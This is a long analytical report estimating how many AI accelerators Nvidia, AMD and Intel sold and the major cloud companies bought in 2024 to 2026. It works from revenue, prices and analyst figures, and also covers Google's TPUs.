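|---|---|---|
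| Microsoft | 660,000 | 635,000 |
| Meta | 400,000 | 374,000 |
| Google | Probably 320,000 | 219,000 |
| Amazon | 290,000 | 246,000 |

Google's entry is uncertain because Voronoi describes the 320,000 as Google's own TPU chips, out of a total of 1.24 million. The chart's author probably swapped the TPU count with the count of other chips. Epoch AI had used a SemiAnalysis report on Google's data centres to estimate that Google's TPUs alone were equivalent to about 650,000 H100s, twice Voronoi's figure.

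You and Owen's figures are higher than Omdia's for all four companies, although they stop six months earlier. By Omdia's count, these companies bought over a million Hopper GPUs in 2024, probably more than half of them after June. A100s can't explain the difference, since all those Nvidia sold in 2022 were equivalent to only about 220,000 H100s. The comparison is another sign that Omdia's counts are low.

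You and Owen's estimates are also very uncertain. They used a price range of $20,000 to $40,000 for an H100, and a range of 12% to 25% for the largest customer's share of revenue. The lowest share and highest price together give about a quarter as many chips as the highest share and lowest price. Such extreme combinations are unlikely, but an estimate of 660,000 chips for one company could easily be wrong by hundreds of thousands.

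In 2026 Epoch AI extended this work to more companies and to chips from other makers. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 63% of the world's AI computing power in the first quarter of 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). These percentages include chips the cloud companies designed themselves, so they are not shares of Nvidia's sales.

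### Resellers, tenants and smugglers

Estimating how many chips one company bought is harder than estimating how many Nvidia sold. An estimate of total sales can start from Nvidia's audited revenue, but Nvidia often sells to a server maker or distributor and has to estimate who the final customer is. Chips can also be installed weeks or months after delivery, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so some chips that Nvidia sold for Microsoft in late 2024 were probably not running until 2025. In December 2024, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company was short of electrical power but no longer short of chips.

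Owning chips is also different from using them. OpenAI trained its models on computers it rented from Microsoft, and Anthropic rented from Amazon and Google. Both companies are missing from Omdia's list, even though they were among the most important users of accelerators. Microsoft also rented some capacity from Oracle and smaller cloud companies, so it could offer OpenAI more than its own purchases suggest. xAI trained Grok 2 on Oracle's chips. Adding rented chips to a company's purchases without subtracting them from the owner's counts them twice.

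Some buyers hid where the chips were going. In a study cited by Epoch AI, Grunewald and Fist estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that smugglers brought more than 100,000 A100s and H100s into China in 2024. If most were H100s, they could do nearly as much arithmetic as all the H20s that Nvidia sold there legally. Epoch's own estimate for 2024 and 2025 combined is 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Most of the smuggled chips seem to have passed through server makers and small cloud companies in Asia. Nvidia's revenue includes them, so smuggling doesn't change the world total, but a list of buyers would place them in the wrong country.

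The order of the largest buyers is more certain than their counts. An error in Nvidia's total sales raises or lowers every company's estimate together, so two companies can have overlapping intervals even when it is fairly clear which one owns more. Omdia and Bloomberg's analysts both put Microsoft far ahead of Meta in 2024, and people at Nvidia told *The Information*, a technology news site, that Microsoft was the company's biggest customer that year. The order of Amazon and Google is less clear, because Bloomberg's analysts put Google ahead in August 2024 and Amazon ahead in January 2025.

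## How many accelerators did AMD sell?

AMD sold about 325,000 MI300Xs in 2024, according to Epoch AI's table of January 2026, which is one for every eight H100s and H200s that Nvidia sold. It also sold the MI300A, a related chip for scientific supercomputers, but Epoch's count of those looks too high. AMD launched both chips in December 2023, so they added little to that year's total. The GPUs AMD sold in 2024 had about a sixth of the combined rated speed of Nvidia's. They brought in only a twentieth as much revenue, and the largest customers used them mainly to run models, so they mattered less for training than their rated speed suggests.

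### The MI300X and the MI300A

Both chips belong to Instinct, AMD's line of data-centre GPUs. An H100 has one large processor die, while the MI300X has eight smaller compute dies stacked on four base dies. Eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory surround them. The MI300X has 192 GB of memory, 2.4 times as much as an H100, and its peak speed in 8-bit calculations is 1.32 times the H100's.

The MI300A has six of the compute dies and three dies of ordinary processor cores, so one package serves as both the accelerator and the server's main processor. It has 128 GB of memory, and its peak rate is three-quarters of the MI300X's, or almost exactly that of an H100.

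SemiAnalysis estimates that a board with eight MI300Xs takes roughly seven months to build. A board that AMD sold at the end of December 2024 had therefore entered production by about the end of May. Orders that arrived in the second half of the year could add little to 2024 sales unless AMD had already started making the chips.

### Five forecasts for one year

AMD doesn't regularly report its GPU revenue, but its chief executive, Lisa Su, gave investors a forecast for 2024 and raised it four times. The last column below shows how many MI300Xs AMD would have to sell to meet each forecast at $12,500 each, the middle of Epoch's price range.

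| Date of forecast | GPU revenue expected in 2024 | MI300Xs at $12,500 each |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | More than $2 billion | 160,000 |
| January 2024 | $3.5 billion | 280,000 |
| April 2024 | $4 billion | 320,000 |
| July 2024 | $4.5 billion | 360,000 |
| October 2024 | More than $5 billion | 400,000 |

The actual figure was over $5 billion, at least two and a half times the first forecast. An analyst who took the October 2023 number literally would have underestimated AMD's 2024 sales by about 60%. Half of the eventual increase came in January, when AMD could still start new chips in time to sell them that year. (The chip numbers are too high as estimates of MI300X sales, because the forecasts covered every Instinct chip.)

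Epoch's AMD data do not cover 2023, but the first forecast helps to estimate sales that year. In October 2023, AMD told investors that it expected about $400 million of GPU revenue in the last quarter. It had just begun to ship MI300As for El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. If all $400 million had come from MI300As at Epoch's central price of about $6,700, AMD would have sold about 60,000 of them. The real number was probably lower, since AMD was still selling older GPUs. This is consistent with TechInsights' total for 2023, which implies about 50,000 AMD data-centre GPUs of all kinds. Nvidia sold about a million H100s and H800s that year, far more than AMD.

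### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI has to separate AMD's GPU revenue from its sales of EPYC server processors before dividing it by price to estimate how many GPUs AMD sold. Two disclosures limit how the revenue can be split. AMD said Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024, and Su said quarterly MI300 revenue first passed $1 billion in the second quarter. Epoch AI assumes GPUs made up about 30% of data-centre revenue in the first quarter and interpolates the shares for the third and fourth.

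| Quarter of 2024 | Data-centre revenue | GPU share | GPU revenue | MI300X | MI300A | MI250X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $2.34 billion | 30% | $0.7 billion | 34,000 | 4,000 | 30,000 |
| Second | $2.83 billion | 36% | Over $1 billion | 81,000 | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Third | $3.55 billion | 42% | $1.5 billion | 94,000 | 44,000 | 4,000 |
| Fourth | $3.86 billion | 47% | $1.8 billion | 115,000 | 52,000 | 4,000 |
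| Year | $12.6 billion | 40% | $5 billion | 325,000 | 110,000 | 45,000 |

The MI250X, AMD's flagship from 2021, counts for only about a fifth of an H100, so the 45,000 sold hardly affect the total. Epoch's methodology gives the GPU share for the whole year as 44%, but $5 billion is 40% of $12.6 billion. This slip seems to have had little effect on the chip counts, since multiplying them by Epoch's central prices gives $5.2 billion.

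In the fourth quarter, for example, GPU revenue was about $1.8 billion, and the counts imply that Epoch's model attributed 79% of it, or $1.44 billion, to the MI300X. At $12,500 each, that is 115,000 chips.

Epoch's model assumes the MI300X sold for between $10,000 and $15,000, with every price in that range equally likely. The evidence for the range is thin, consisting of a report in Tom's Hardware and an estimate by analysts at the bank Citi that Microsoft was paying about $10,000. The model attributes about $4.1 billion in sales to the MI300X for the year, which works out to 406,000 chips at the lowest price and 271,000 at the highest. Adding up Epoch's quarterly 90% intervals gives a similar range of 256,000 to 412,000, which is wider in percentage terms than the range for Nvidia's H100s and H200s.

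### Meta, Microsoft and a forecast of half a million

KeyBanc, an American investment bank, forecast that AMD would sell 500,000 MI300 chips in 2024, the same number that de Vries-Gao assumed in his packaging estimate. If all of them were MI300Xs, the $4.1 billion in sales that Epoch attributes to that chip would imply a price of about $8,100 each, well below any reported price. The forecast is more plausible if it included MI300As, because Epoch's total for the two chips is 435,000. Even then, to sell 500,000, AMD would have had to earn about $10,000 per chip on average and sell very few older GPUs.

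Omdia estimated that Meta bought 173,000 MI300 chips in 2024 and Microsoft bought 96,000, for a total of 269,000. That is 83% of Epoch's MI300X count and leaves only 56,000 for all other buyers, including Oracle and smaller cloud companies.

The two estimates are compatible, but Epoch's may be a little low. Omdia's counts of Nvidia chips for the four big American cloud companies totaled a quarter less than Nvidia's own figure. If Omdia missed the same share of AMD's chips, Meta and Microsoft alone bought about 359,000. Both companies were also large enough to demand discounts. If most MI300Xs went to buyers who paid close to $10,000, the average price must have been below $12,500. At $11,000, for example, Epoch's revenue figure gives 369,000 chips.

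### Too many MI300As

Epoch's figure of 110,000 MI300As is harder to believe. El Capitan, the only large system known to use them, has about 44,500. Its sister machine, Tuolumne, is about a tenth of its size, and the other known systems are smaller still. More than half of the MI300As in the table therefore have no obvious buyer.

The timing is also odd, because Epoch places most of the El Capitan deliveries in the second and third quarters of 2024 in its notes, with sales falling afterwards, but its table shows the highest sales in the fourth quarter. AMD was already shipping chips for the machine in October 2023, so some of the 44,500 belong to that year, which makes the excess in 2024 larger.

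The MI300A's low price probably explains much of this. Epoch estimates it at $6,000 to $7,500 from El Capitan's cost and the number of chips in it. The model therefore converts every $100 million of MI300A revenue into about 15,000 chips, compared with only 8,000 for the MI300X. It assigns the MI300A about $740 million, or 14% of AMD's GPU revenue for the year, whereas El Capitan's chips would have cost only about $300 million.

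If the other $440 million really came from the MI300X, AMD would have sold about 35,000 more of those, for a total of 360,000, and 65,000 fewer MI300As. The combined rating of all its 2024 GPUs would fall only 3%, from 547,000 H100-equivalents to about 528,000. The error, if it is one, matters for counting AMD's chips but hardly affects estimates of computing power.

Together with the likely discounts, this suggests that AMD sold more than 325,000 MI300Xs in 2024, perhaps 350,000 to 400,000. But no one outside AMD knows the average price, and the number could still be lower if smaller customers paid much more than Microsoft did.

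### Why rated speed flatters the MI300X

Prices suggest that buyers valued an MI300X at less than 1.32 H100s. At Epoch's central prices for 2024, they paid about $9,500 per H100-equivalent from AMD and about $28,200 from Nvidia. Part of the gap has other causes, since Nvidia's revenue per chip includes some server parts and a newcomer often has to undercut the market leader. But companies like Microsoft and Meta could test both chips, and they still bought more of Nvidia's at nearly three times the price per unit of rated speed.

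AMD claimed less training performance for the MI300X than its ratings imply. At launch, it said that a server with eight MI300X chips matched an eight-H100 server in training a model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Its claims of up to 1.6 times the H100's speed were for inference.

SemiAnalysis tested the chips independently and published its training results in December 2024. In 16-bit matrix multiplication, the basic operation of training, the MI300X reached about 620 trillion operations per second out of a rated 1,307 trillion. The H100 reached about 720 trillion out of 989 trillion. By this measure, an MI300X was equivalent to 0.86 of an H100, and the 325,000 that AMD sold were equivalent to about 280,000 H100s, instead of the 429,000 implied by the rated speeds.

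The testers blamed software for most of the shortfall. Programmers usually write for GPUs using libraries of ready-made routines, and a chip's speed depends on how well those routines fit it. Nvidia had been developing its software, CUDA, since the 2000s, and most AI researchers wrote their programs with Nvidia chips in mind. SemiAnalysis found so many bugs in AMD's equivalent, ROCm, that it could not train models properly with the public version and needed repeated help from AMD's engineers. A company with its own large engineering team could work around such problems, but a smaller one might prefer to pay more for an H100.

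Su replied within days, thanking SemiAnalysis for the criticism. She said AMD had put a lot of work into tuning the software for particular customers and their workloads, but still had much to do for everyone else. This partly answers the criticism, since Meta and Microsoft, which bought most of the chips, probably got better results than an outsider using the public software. But it also amounts to an admission that many other buyers could not reach the rated speed.

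The connections between chips were another weakness. In an eight-GPU server, each MI300X has a separate link to each of the other seven, and each link carries 64 GB per second in one direction. An H100 is connected through switches, so it can send data to any one neighbour at 450 GB per second. Total bandwidth per chip is nearly equal when all eight exchange data at once, but AMD's chips are much slower to share results when a program divides its work among only two or four. Large training runs also need fast connections between servers, and SemiAnalysis found that AMD's software for communication between servers was slower too.

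The MI300X was better suited to inference, mostly because of its large memory. The 405 billion parameters of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 GB in 16-bit numbers. A server with eight MI300Xs has 1,536 GB of memory, which is enough to run the model. A server with eight H100s has only 640 GB, so the operator must either use two servers or store the parameters less precisely.

The advantage was smaller for models that fit on both. In August 2024, AMD submitted its first results for the MI300X to MLPerf, an industry benchmark whose participants check one another's entries. A server with eight MI300Xs ran Llama 2 70B, a much smaller model, at about the same speed as eight H100s. AMD submitted no training results until June 2025.

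Rated speed can be a misleading guide to how much AMD's chips added to training compute. Omdia estimates that Meta bought 173,000 AMD chips and 224,000 Hopper GPUs in the same year. By rated speed, the AMD chips equal about 229,000 H100s, slightly more than the number of Hopper GPUs. Yet Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000 H100s, and one of its executives said at an AMD event that MI300Xs handled all of the model's live traffic. Microsoft also used the MI300X to run OpenAI's models for customers, and the MI300As in El Capitan are used mostly for scientific simulation. An estimate of the compute available for training in 2024 should therefore count AMD's chips as far fewer than the 547,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch's table, although they did free some Nvidia chips for training by taking over inference work.

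### A bad half-year, then the MI350

AMD's GPU sales fell in early 2025. The table shows Epoch's estimates, again from the January 2026 release.

| Quarter | MI300 series and older | MI325X | MI350 series | Total chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth, 2024 | 171,000 | None | None | 171,000 | 205,000 |
| First, 2025 | 90,000 | 33,000 | None | 122,000 | 160,000 |
| Second, 2025 | 46,000 | 27,000 | 4,000 | 77,000 | 105,000 |
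| Third, 2025 | 46,000 | 20,000 | 49,000 | 114,000 | 203,000 |

The MI325X was an MI300X with more memory, as the H200 was an H100 with more memory. By the time it reached customers, they could already order Nvidia's far faster B200, and demand was weaker than AMD had expected. Epoch's price range for the MI325X starts at $10,000, no higher than for the MI300X, to allow for discounts to the largest buyers.

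Export controls made the slump worse. In April 2025 the US government blocked sales of the MI308, a cut-down version of the MI300X that AMD had made for China. AMD took an $800 million charge in the second quarter, mainly for chips it could no longer sell, and reported an operating loss of $134 million for the quarter.

AMD reported no MI308 revenue from China in the third quarter, but about $390 million in the fourth. It also said it had reversed about $360 million of the earlier charge, reducing the net cost for the year to $440 million. Epoch had doubted whether the MI308 ever shipped in large numbers. If AMD charged about as much as Nvidia did for the H20, $390 million would have bought roughly 34,000 chips.

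AMD released the MI350 series, its competitor to Nvidia's Blackwell, in June 2025, ahead of schedule. On its third-quarter results call, the company attributed a 22% rise in data-centre revenue to the MI350 series and gains in server processors. Epoch estimates that AMD sold a third fewer GPUs in that quarter than at the end of 2024 but about the same amount of rated computing power, because each MI350X counts as 2.3 H100s.

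The split between GPUs and server processors is less certain for 2025 than for 2024, because AMD gave no annual GPU figure comparable to the $5 billion. Epoch estimates GPU revenue in the third quarter at $1.7 billion to $2.4 billion. *AMD's next-generation AI chips set to power 2026 data center growth* (Negi, 2026) reports that analysts expected GPU revenue to rise by 114% to $15 billion in 2026, which implies about $7 billion in 2025. On that figure, GPU revenue grew by about 40% in 2025, despite falling in the first two quarters.

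### The latest figures

The most recent estimate of GPU revenue alone is for the second quarter of 2026. Sharma (2026), in *AMD postQ*, puts it at $2.8 billion, about three times as much as a year earlier, from 159,000 GPUs at an average of $18,561. These numbers come from Visible Alpha, a service that collects analysts' models, and are slightly inconsistent, since 159,000 chips at that price would bring in $2.95 billion. The price is also well below Epoch's range of $22,000 to $30,000 for the MI350 series, at which $2.8 billion would buy only 93,000 to 127,000 GPUs. Either AMD was still selling many older chips or large customers got substantial discounts.

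In the third quarter of 2026, AMD's data-centre revenue reached a record $8.5 billion, up 97% from a year earlier. Not all of that growth came from accelerators. In *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth*, Wheatley (2026) links much of it to AI agents, which run partly on ordinary processors. In *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*, Kovar (2026) reports that server sales to both cloud companies and other businesses more than doubled.

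That remark sets a rough upper limit on GPU revenue. If Epoch's range for the third quarter of 2025 is right, AMD's data-centre business earned $1.9 billion to $2.6 billion that quarter from products other than GPUs. Doubling those amounts and subtracting them from $8.5 billion leaves at most $3.2 billion to $4.6 billion for GPUs. To reach the $15 billion that analysts forecast for 2026, AMD would then need about $4.8 billion or more in GPU revenue in the fourth quarter, if the first quarter was no better than the second.

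AMD expects much of its growth to come from Helios, a rack that connects many of its newest GPUs, the MI455X, so they can work together on large models. AMD began shipping the chip in volume in the third quarter, and Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle are running the first racks. In March, the analysts in Negi's survey expected AMD to sell about 258,000 chips of this generation in 2026, at roughly $31,000 each.

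Estimating the number of these chips from revenue will be harder than it was for the MI300X, because some customers also receive warrants to buy AMD shares. Observer's *Lisa Su Is Giving AMD's Biggest A.I. Customers a Stake* (2026) reports that Meta and OpenAI each hold warrants for up to 160 million shares, which depend partly on how much they buy. The warrants work like a discount, and American accounting rules generally require a company to subtract the value of shares it gives to customers from its revenue. Dividing AMD's reported revenue by the contract price would therefore give too low a count.

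## Why did Intel miss its sales targets?

Intel missed its 2024 target because too few customers wanted its Gaudi accelerators, not because it ran short of them. It had forecast more than $500 million of Gaudi revenue, about a tenth of what AMD earned from GPUs that year, but dropped that forecast in October. It also took $922 million in charges on Gaudi inventory, more than the revenue it had forecast. At list prices, revenue below $500 million would equal sales of fewer than 32,000 Gaudi 3s or 62,000 of the cheaper Gaudi 2s.

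### Gaudi 2 and Gaudi 3

Intel entered the accelerator market by buying other companies. It paid $350 million for Nervana in 2016, but Fortune (2024) reports that Nvidia had overtaken Nervana's technology by the time Intel had chips to sell. In 2019 it paid $2 billion for Habana Labs, the Israeli startup that designed Gaudi.

Gaudi 3 has two connected processor dies, with a total of eight matrix engines, which multiply grids of numbers, and 64 programmable cores for other calculations. Gaudi 2 has two matrix engines and 24 cores, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel says it will miss its AI goals with Gaudi 3*. Gaudi 3 also has 24 Ethernet ports, so operators can link chips with standard network equipment.

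| | Gaudi 2 | Gaudi 3 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 96 GB | 128 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory speed, terabytes per second | About 2.4 | 3.7 | 3.35 |
| Peak 8-bit rate, trillion operations per second | About 865 | 1,835 | 1,979 |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.44 | 0.93 | 1 |
| Price per chip in 2024 | $8,125 (list) | $15,625 (list) | About $28,200 (Epoch's estimate) |

The rated speed of Gaudi 3 comes from Data Center Dynamics. The Gaudi prices come from *Computex*, an Intel press release from June 2024, which listed a baseboard with eight Gaudi 2s at $65,000 and one with eight Gaudi 3s at $125,000.

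Intel estimated that the Gaudi 3 kit cost two-thirds as much as comparable products. That implies about $23,400 for each rival chip, close to SemiAnalysis' figure of $24,000 for an H100. In a January 2025 presentation, Intel put the H100 at $33,437, which made Gaudi 3 seem less than half the price. The later comparison is less fair because it uses a retailer's price for the H100 but Intel's own price to server makers for Gaudi 3.

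Gaudi was probably not much cheaper than AMD's chips, although TechTarget's *Intel beats expectations, but AI chip Gaudi disappoints* describes it as much cheaper than both AMD's and Nvidia's. Gaudi 3 cost about $16,900 per H100-equivalent at list price, while the MI300X cost about $9,500 at Epoch's central price. In 16-bit arithmetic, where Gaudi 3 is relatively stronger, it was about 11% cheaper than the MI300X for the same rated speed. Large customers may have paid less than list price, but a company willing to use unfamiliar software had no obvious reason to choose Intel over AMD.

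### Possible deals, forecasts and revenue

A sales pipeline is the total value of the deals a company hopes to make, including many that it is still only discussing. A forecast is the revenue it expects after allowing for deals that fall through. Revenue is what it records once it has delivered the chips. Intel's public figures changed from one measure to another, as Reuters' *A year on, Intel's touted AI-chip deals have fallen short* (2024) and the longer investigation that preceded it show:

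| Date | Intel's figure | What it measured | Gaudi 3s at list price |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Over $1 billion | Possible deals through 2024 | 64,000 |
| January 2024 | Over $2 billion | Possible deals | 128,000 |
| April 2024 | Over $500 million | Forecast revenue for 2024 | 32,000 |
| 31 October 2024 | Below $500 million | Expected revenue for 2024 | Fewer than 32,000 |

If Intel's January figure of $2 billion and its April figure of $500 million covered the same deals, Intel expected about a quarter of them to succeed. The drop does not mean that Intel lost $1.5 billion of orders between those months. An analyst who treated the January figure as a forecast would have overestimated Intel's 2024 accelerator sales at least fourfold. The July figure also included other products, since Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, said only that Gaudi made up "the lion's share".

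The October announcement was a real miss, because Intel was withdrawing a forecast, in the same week that AMD raised its own.

### The Reuters investigation

Two days before Intel withdrew its forecast, Reuters published an investigation based on internal videos and documents and interviews with about four dozen current and former employees. Calcalist's *Pat Gelsinger's Intel vision* reproduces the text. Three people told Reuters that Intel's teams had estimated they could sell at most $500 million of AI chips. At a meeting in the second quarter of 2023, Gelsinger reportedly said this was not enough and Intel needed to tell Wall Street it could reach at least $1 billion.

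According to two sources, Intel then adjusted its calculation to justify the higher number, partly by including chips unrelated to Gaudi. Two people also said that when Gelsinger announced the figure in July, Intel had secured far less supply than it would need from TSMC, which manufactures Gaudi.

Intel replied that Gelsinger had accurately described prospective deals, not sales. "No company converts 100% of its pipeline into revenue," it said, and it did not apologize for its ambitious internal targets.

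The reply correctly describes what a pipeline is, and a company can honestly report $1 billion of possible deals while expecting to win only half of them. But it does not address the more serious allegation, that Gelsinger chose the number first and employees then looked for deals to support it. The sources were anonymous, so outsiders cannot check their account, but later events fit it well. Intel's public forecast in April 2024 started at $500 million, the amount its teams had reportedly considered the maximum, and its sales fell short of that.

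Reuters also reported that TSMC withdrew a discount of about 40% on 3-nanometre wafers after Gelsinger publicly questioned Taiwan's stability in 2021. Losing the discount probably had little effect on Gaudi 3, which TSMC makes on its 5-nanometre process. Advanced packaging was scarce in 2023, so Intel could have struggled to get enough accelerators even if it had been on good terms with TSMC.

### A surplus, not a shortage

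By 2024 Intel had more accelerator inventory than it expected to sell. Gelsinger and Zinsner (2024) reported in *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* that Intel wrote down $300 million of this inventory in the third quarter because it expected less revenue. A company writes down inventory when it no longer expects to recover the full cost. Intel's annual report puts the year's total charges related to Gaudi inventory at $922 million.

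If all of those charges were for finished Gaudi 3s, and each chip cost Intel less than its list price to make, the charges would cover more than 59,000 chips, almost twice as many as Intel needed to sell to meet its forecast. The true number could be quite different, because the charges may also cover Gaudi 2s, parts, or orders Intel could not cancel. Even so, charges this large are hard to explain if Intel was short of chips.

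The supply problem that Reuters described could still have been real in July 2023. Intel may have ordered more chips to support its higher target, then received them when demand was weaker than it had hoped. In that case, a shortage would explain why the $1 billion figure was unrealistic when Gelsinger announced it, but not why Intel failed to sell $500 million of chips in 2024.

The Next Platform's *Intel Takes The Big Restructuring Hits As It Looks Ahead* (2024) estimated sales by subtracting the $300 million write-down from the $500 million target, which left $200 million, or 12,800 Gaudi 3s. But a write-down reduces the value of unsold stock, which Intel records at cost, and does not reduce revenue. Subtracting the full year's $922 million instead would give negative sales. Intel may have sold about 12,800 chips, but the write-down is not evidence for that number.

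### Software and the change of chips

Gelsinger blamed the slow sales on the change from Gaudi 2 to Gaudi 3 and on software that was not easy enough to use. The change of chips hurt sales. TechTarget's *Intel rolls out AI chips amid financial turmoil* reports that Intel released Gaudi 3 to server makers only in late September, which left about three months to sell it in 2024. Customers had known since April that it was coming, and they had good reason to wait because it offered more than twice Gaudi 2's 8-bit speed for less than twice the price.

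But this does not explain why the forecast was wrong, because Gaudi 3 arrived on schedule and Intel already knew about the change of chips when it made the forecast in April. It must have expected either more customers to keep buying Gaudi 2 or faster sales of Gaudi 3 at the end of the year.

Software is a more convincing explanation. By Intel's specifications, Gaudi 3 was nearly twice as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic and cost a little over half as much, yet customers bought millions of H100s and H200s. Gelsinger called Gaudi 3's benchmark results impressive, but a chipmaker's engineers can spend months tuning the programs used in a benchmark, while customers have to get their own models running. Most customers had written their programs for Nvidia's GPUs and would have had to adapt them for Gaudi, which is not a GPU.

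Customers also had reason to hesitate because Intel planned to replace Gaudi with Falcon Shores, a chip that would combine the Gaudi and GPU designs. A customer who adapted its programs to Gaudi might soon have had to adapt them again. Intel was also cutting more than 15% of its workforce, and The Next Platform warned that the people who could help with Gaudi's software might no longer work at Intel.

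Jack Gold, an analyst quoted by TechTarget, thought the target had been too optimistic from the start. He said most AI chips sold at the time were for training, which Gaudi was not especially good at. Gelsinger had said in August that Nvidia was "so far ahead" in that market. Constellation Research's *Intel defends Gaudi 3 as it misses 2024 sales targets* reports that on the October call he presented Gaudi mainly as a companion to Intel's ordinary processors, for companies running AI models on their own data. Vivek Arya of Bank of America was not satisfied and asked him, "What is Intel's AI strategy right now?" (CGTN, 2024).

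The change of chips probably reduced sales in the middle of 2024, and poor software was probably the bigger deterrent to customers before and after the change. Both problems mattered more because Intel's initial estimate of demand was unrealistically high.

### At most one per cent of Nvidia's computing power

Intel did not give a new figure when it withdrew its forecast, so $500 million is only an upper limit on revenue. That means Intel sold fewer than 32,000 chips if all were Gaudi 3, or fewer than about 61,500 if all were Gaudi 2. Gaudi 2 probably made up a large share of the chips sold, since Gaudi 3 came out late in the year.

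| 2024 | Intel | AMD | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from accelerators | Under $0.5 billion | Over $5 billion | About $100 billion |
| Chips | Under 32,000 to 61,500, depending on the mix | 480,000 | 3.84 million |
| H100-equivalents | Under 30,000 | 547,000 | 3.3 million |

Nvidia's revenue is for its fiscal 2025, and the counts for AMD and Nvidia are Epoch's.

The mix of Gaudi 2s and Gaudi 3s hardly changes the limit in H100-equivalents, which is about 29,700 if all the chips were Gaudi 3s and 26,900 if all were Gaudi 2s. Discounts would raise both figures, because the same revenue would then come from more chips. With an average discount of 25%, Intel could have sold up to about 43,000 Gaudi 3s, or 40,000 H100-equivalents, which is still only 1.2% of Nvidia's total.

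At list prices, adding Gaudi would raise Epoch AI's 2024 total for Nvidia and AMD by less than 1%, which is much smaller than the uncertainty in Nvidia's sales alone.

### What happened to the plans for 2025

In October 2024 Taiwan's *Economic Daily News* reported that Intel had cut its 2025 shipment target for Gaudi 3 from 300,000–350,000 units to 200,000–250,000. TrendForce's *Intel May Cut Gaudi 3's 2025 Shipment Target by 30%* (2024) repeats the figures. They came from unnamed industry sources and Intel declined to comment, so they are not company guidance.

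Even the lower target, 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3s, would have brought in $3.1 billion to $3.9 billion at list price, six to eight times the 2024 forecast that Intel withdrew later that month. Intel's whole data-centre division had revenue of about $3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2024. The sources may have been describing orders that Intel had discussed with its suppliers rather than the number of chips it could sell.

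Intel almost certainly fell far short of that target too. In January 2025, it reported further reserves for unsold Gaudi inventory (Holthaus and Zinsner, 2025, *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments*). Michelle Johnston Holthaus, then interim co-chief executive, said that Intel was not yet taking part in the market for cloud AI data centres "in a meaningful way". Sales of 200,000 Gaudi 3s would have made it one of Intel's most important data-centre products, but Intel's annual report for 2025 does not list it among the data-centre division's key products.

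Holthaus also announced that Intel would use Falcon Shores only as an internal test chip. Its planned successor is Jaguar Shores, part of a system that fills a rack. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's roadmaps examined* gives 2027 as the expected date for Jaguar Shores.

Before then, Intel plans to sell Crescent Island, a GPU for inference that it announced in 2025. Intel officially named it GPU D-Series in October 2026 and set a target of 1,300 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Crescent Island AI accelerator officially powers new GPU D-Series products*. That is about two-thirds of the rate of the H100, which first shipped four years earlier.

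Crescent Island uses LPDDR5X, a type of memory common in phones and laptops, so Intel does not have to compete with Nvidia for high-bandwidth memory. Intel's own card will hold 160 GB, and its partners can build versions with up to 480 GB (Mohan and Jiang, 2026, *Crescent Island*). The memory is slow for an accelerator, at 1.5 terabytes per second. Reading all 160 GB once takes about 107 milliseconds, compared with 24 milliseconds for the H100's 80 GB. The chip is therefore more likely to suit customers who need to store a lot of data cheaply than those who need the fastest answers.

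According to *Intel resets its AI accelerator roadmap* (Peddie, 2026), Intel still sells Gaudi 3 and supports Gaudi 2, but its new accelerators are all GPUs.

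## How much did Google, Amazon and Chinese makers add?

Nvidia and AMD GPUs provided about three-quarters of the AI computing power delivered in 2024. Most of the rest came from accelerators that Google and Amazon designed for their own data centres, with a smaller part from Huawei in China. The world total was about 5.1 million H100-equivalents, of which Nvidia supplied about 65%.

Counting only GPUs especially understates Google's computing power. By Omdia's count, Google bought 169,000 Hopper GPUs in 2024, about a third as many as Microsoft. But Epoch AI estimates that Google also bought enough of its own chips that year to match about 728,000 H100s. Largely because of its own chips, Google owned more AI computing power than any other company by the end of 2025, according to Epoch.

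### Google's TPUs

Google's accelerator is the TPU, or tensor processing unit. Google designs the overall layout, and the American chip company Broadcom does the detailed engineering, orders the chips from TSMC and sells them to Google. Google doesn't disclose how many it buys, but Broadcom reports its revenue from AI chips, so Epoch AI can estimate the number by dividing revenue by price, as it does for Nvidia.

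Broadcom's revenue from AI chips was $12.2 billion in its fiscal 2024, which ended about two months before the calendar year did. Its executives have said that custom accelerators make up 65% to 70% of its AI chip revenue, which would be $8 billion to $8.5 billion, and that networking chips make up the rest. Meta, the other main customer for custom accelerators, reported spending about $987 million with Broadcom in 2024, which it had to disclose because Broadcom's chief executive sits on its board. Subtracting Meta's spending leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google.

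To estimate the price of a TPU, Epoch adds up the cost of the processor die, memory, packaging and other parts, and then allows for Broadcom's profit:

price to Google = production cost ÷ (1 − Broadcom's gross margin)

The TPU v5p, for example, costs about $2,600 to make. At a margin of 60%, Google would pay $6,500 for it. Epoch assumes a margin of 50% to 65% and gets a median price of about $6,000. Raising the margin from 50% to 65% increases every price by 43% and reduces the estimated number of chips by 30%.

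Epoch also has to estimate how many of each version Google bought, and for this it relies heavily on conversations with industry experts. Its January 2026 table gives these totals for 2024:

| TPU version | Median price to Google | Chips | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | $2,700 | 1,451,000 | 0.20 | 288,000 |
| v5p | $6,000 | 522,000 | 0.46 | 242,000 |
| v6e | $4,100 | 214,000 | 0.93 | 198,000 |
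| Total | | 2,187,000 | 0.33 | 728,000 |

Two-thirds of the TPUs were v5es, small and cheap inference chips with a fifth of an H100's rated speed. This is the main reason 2.2 million TPUs equal only 0.73 million H100s.

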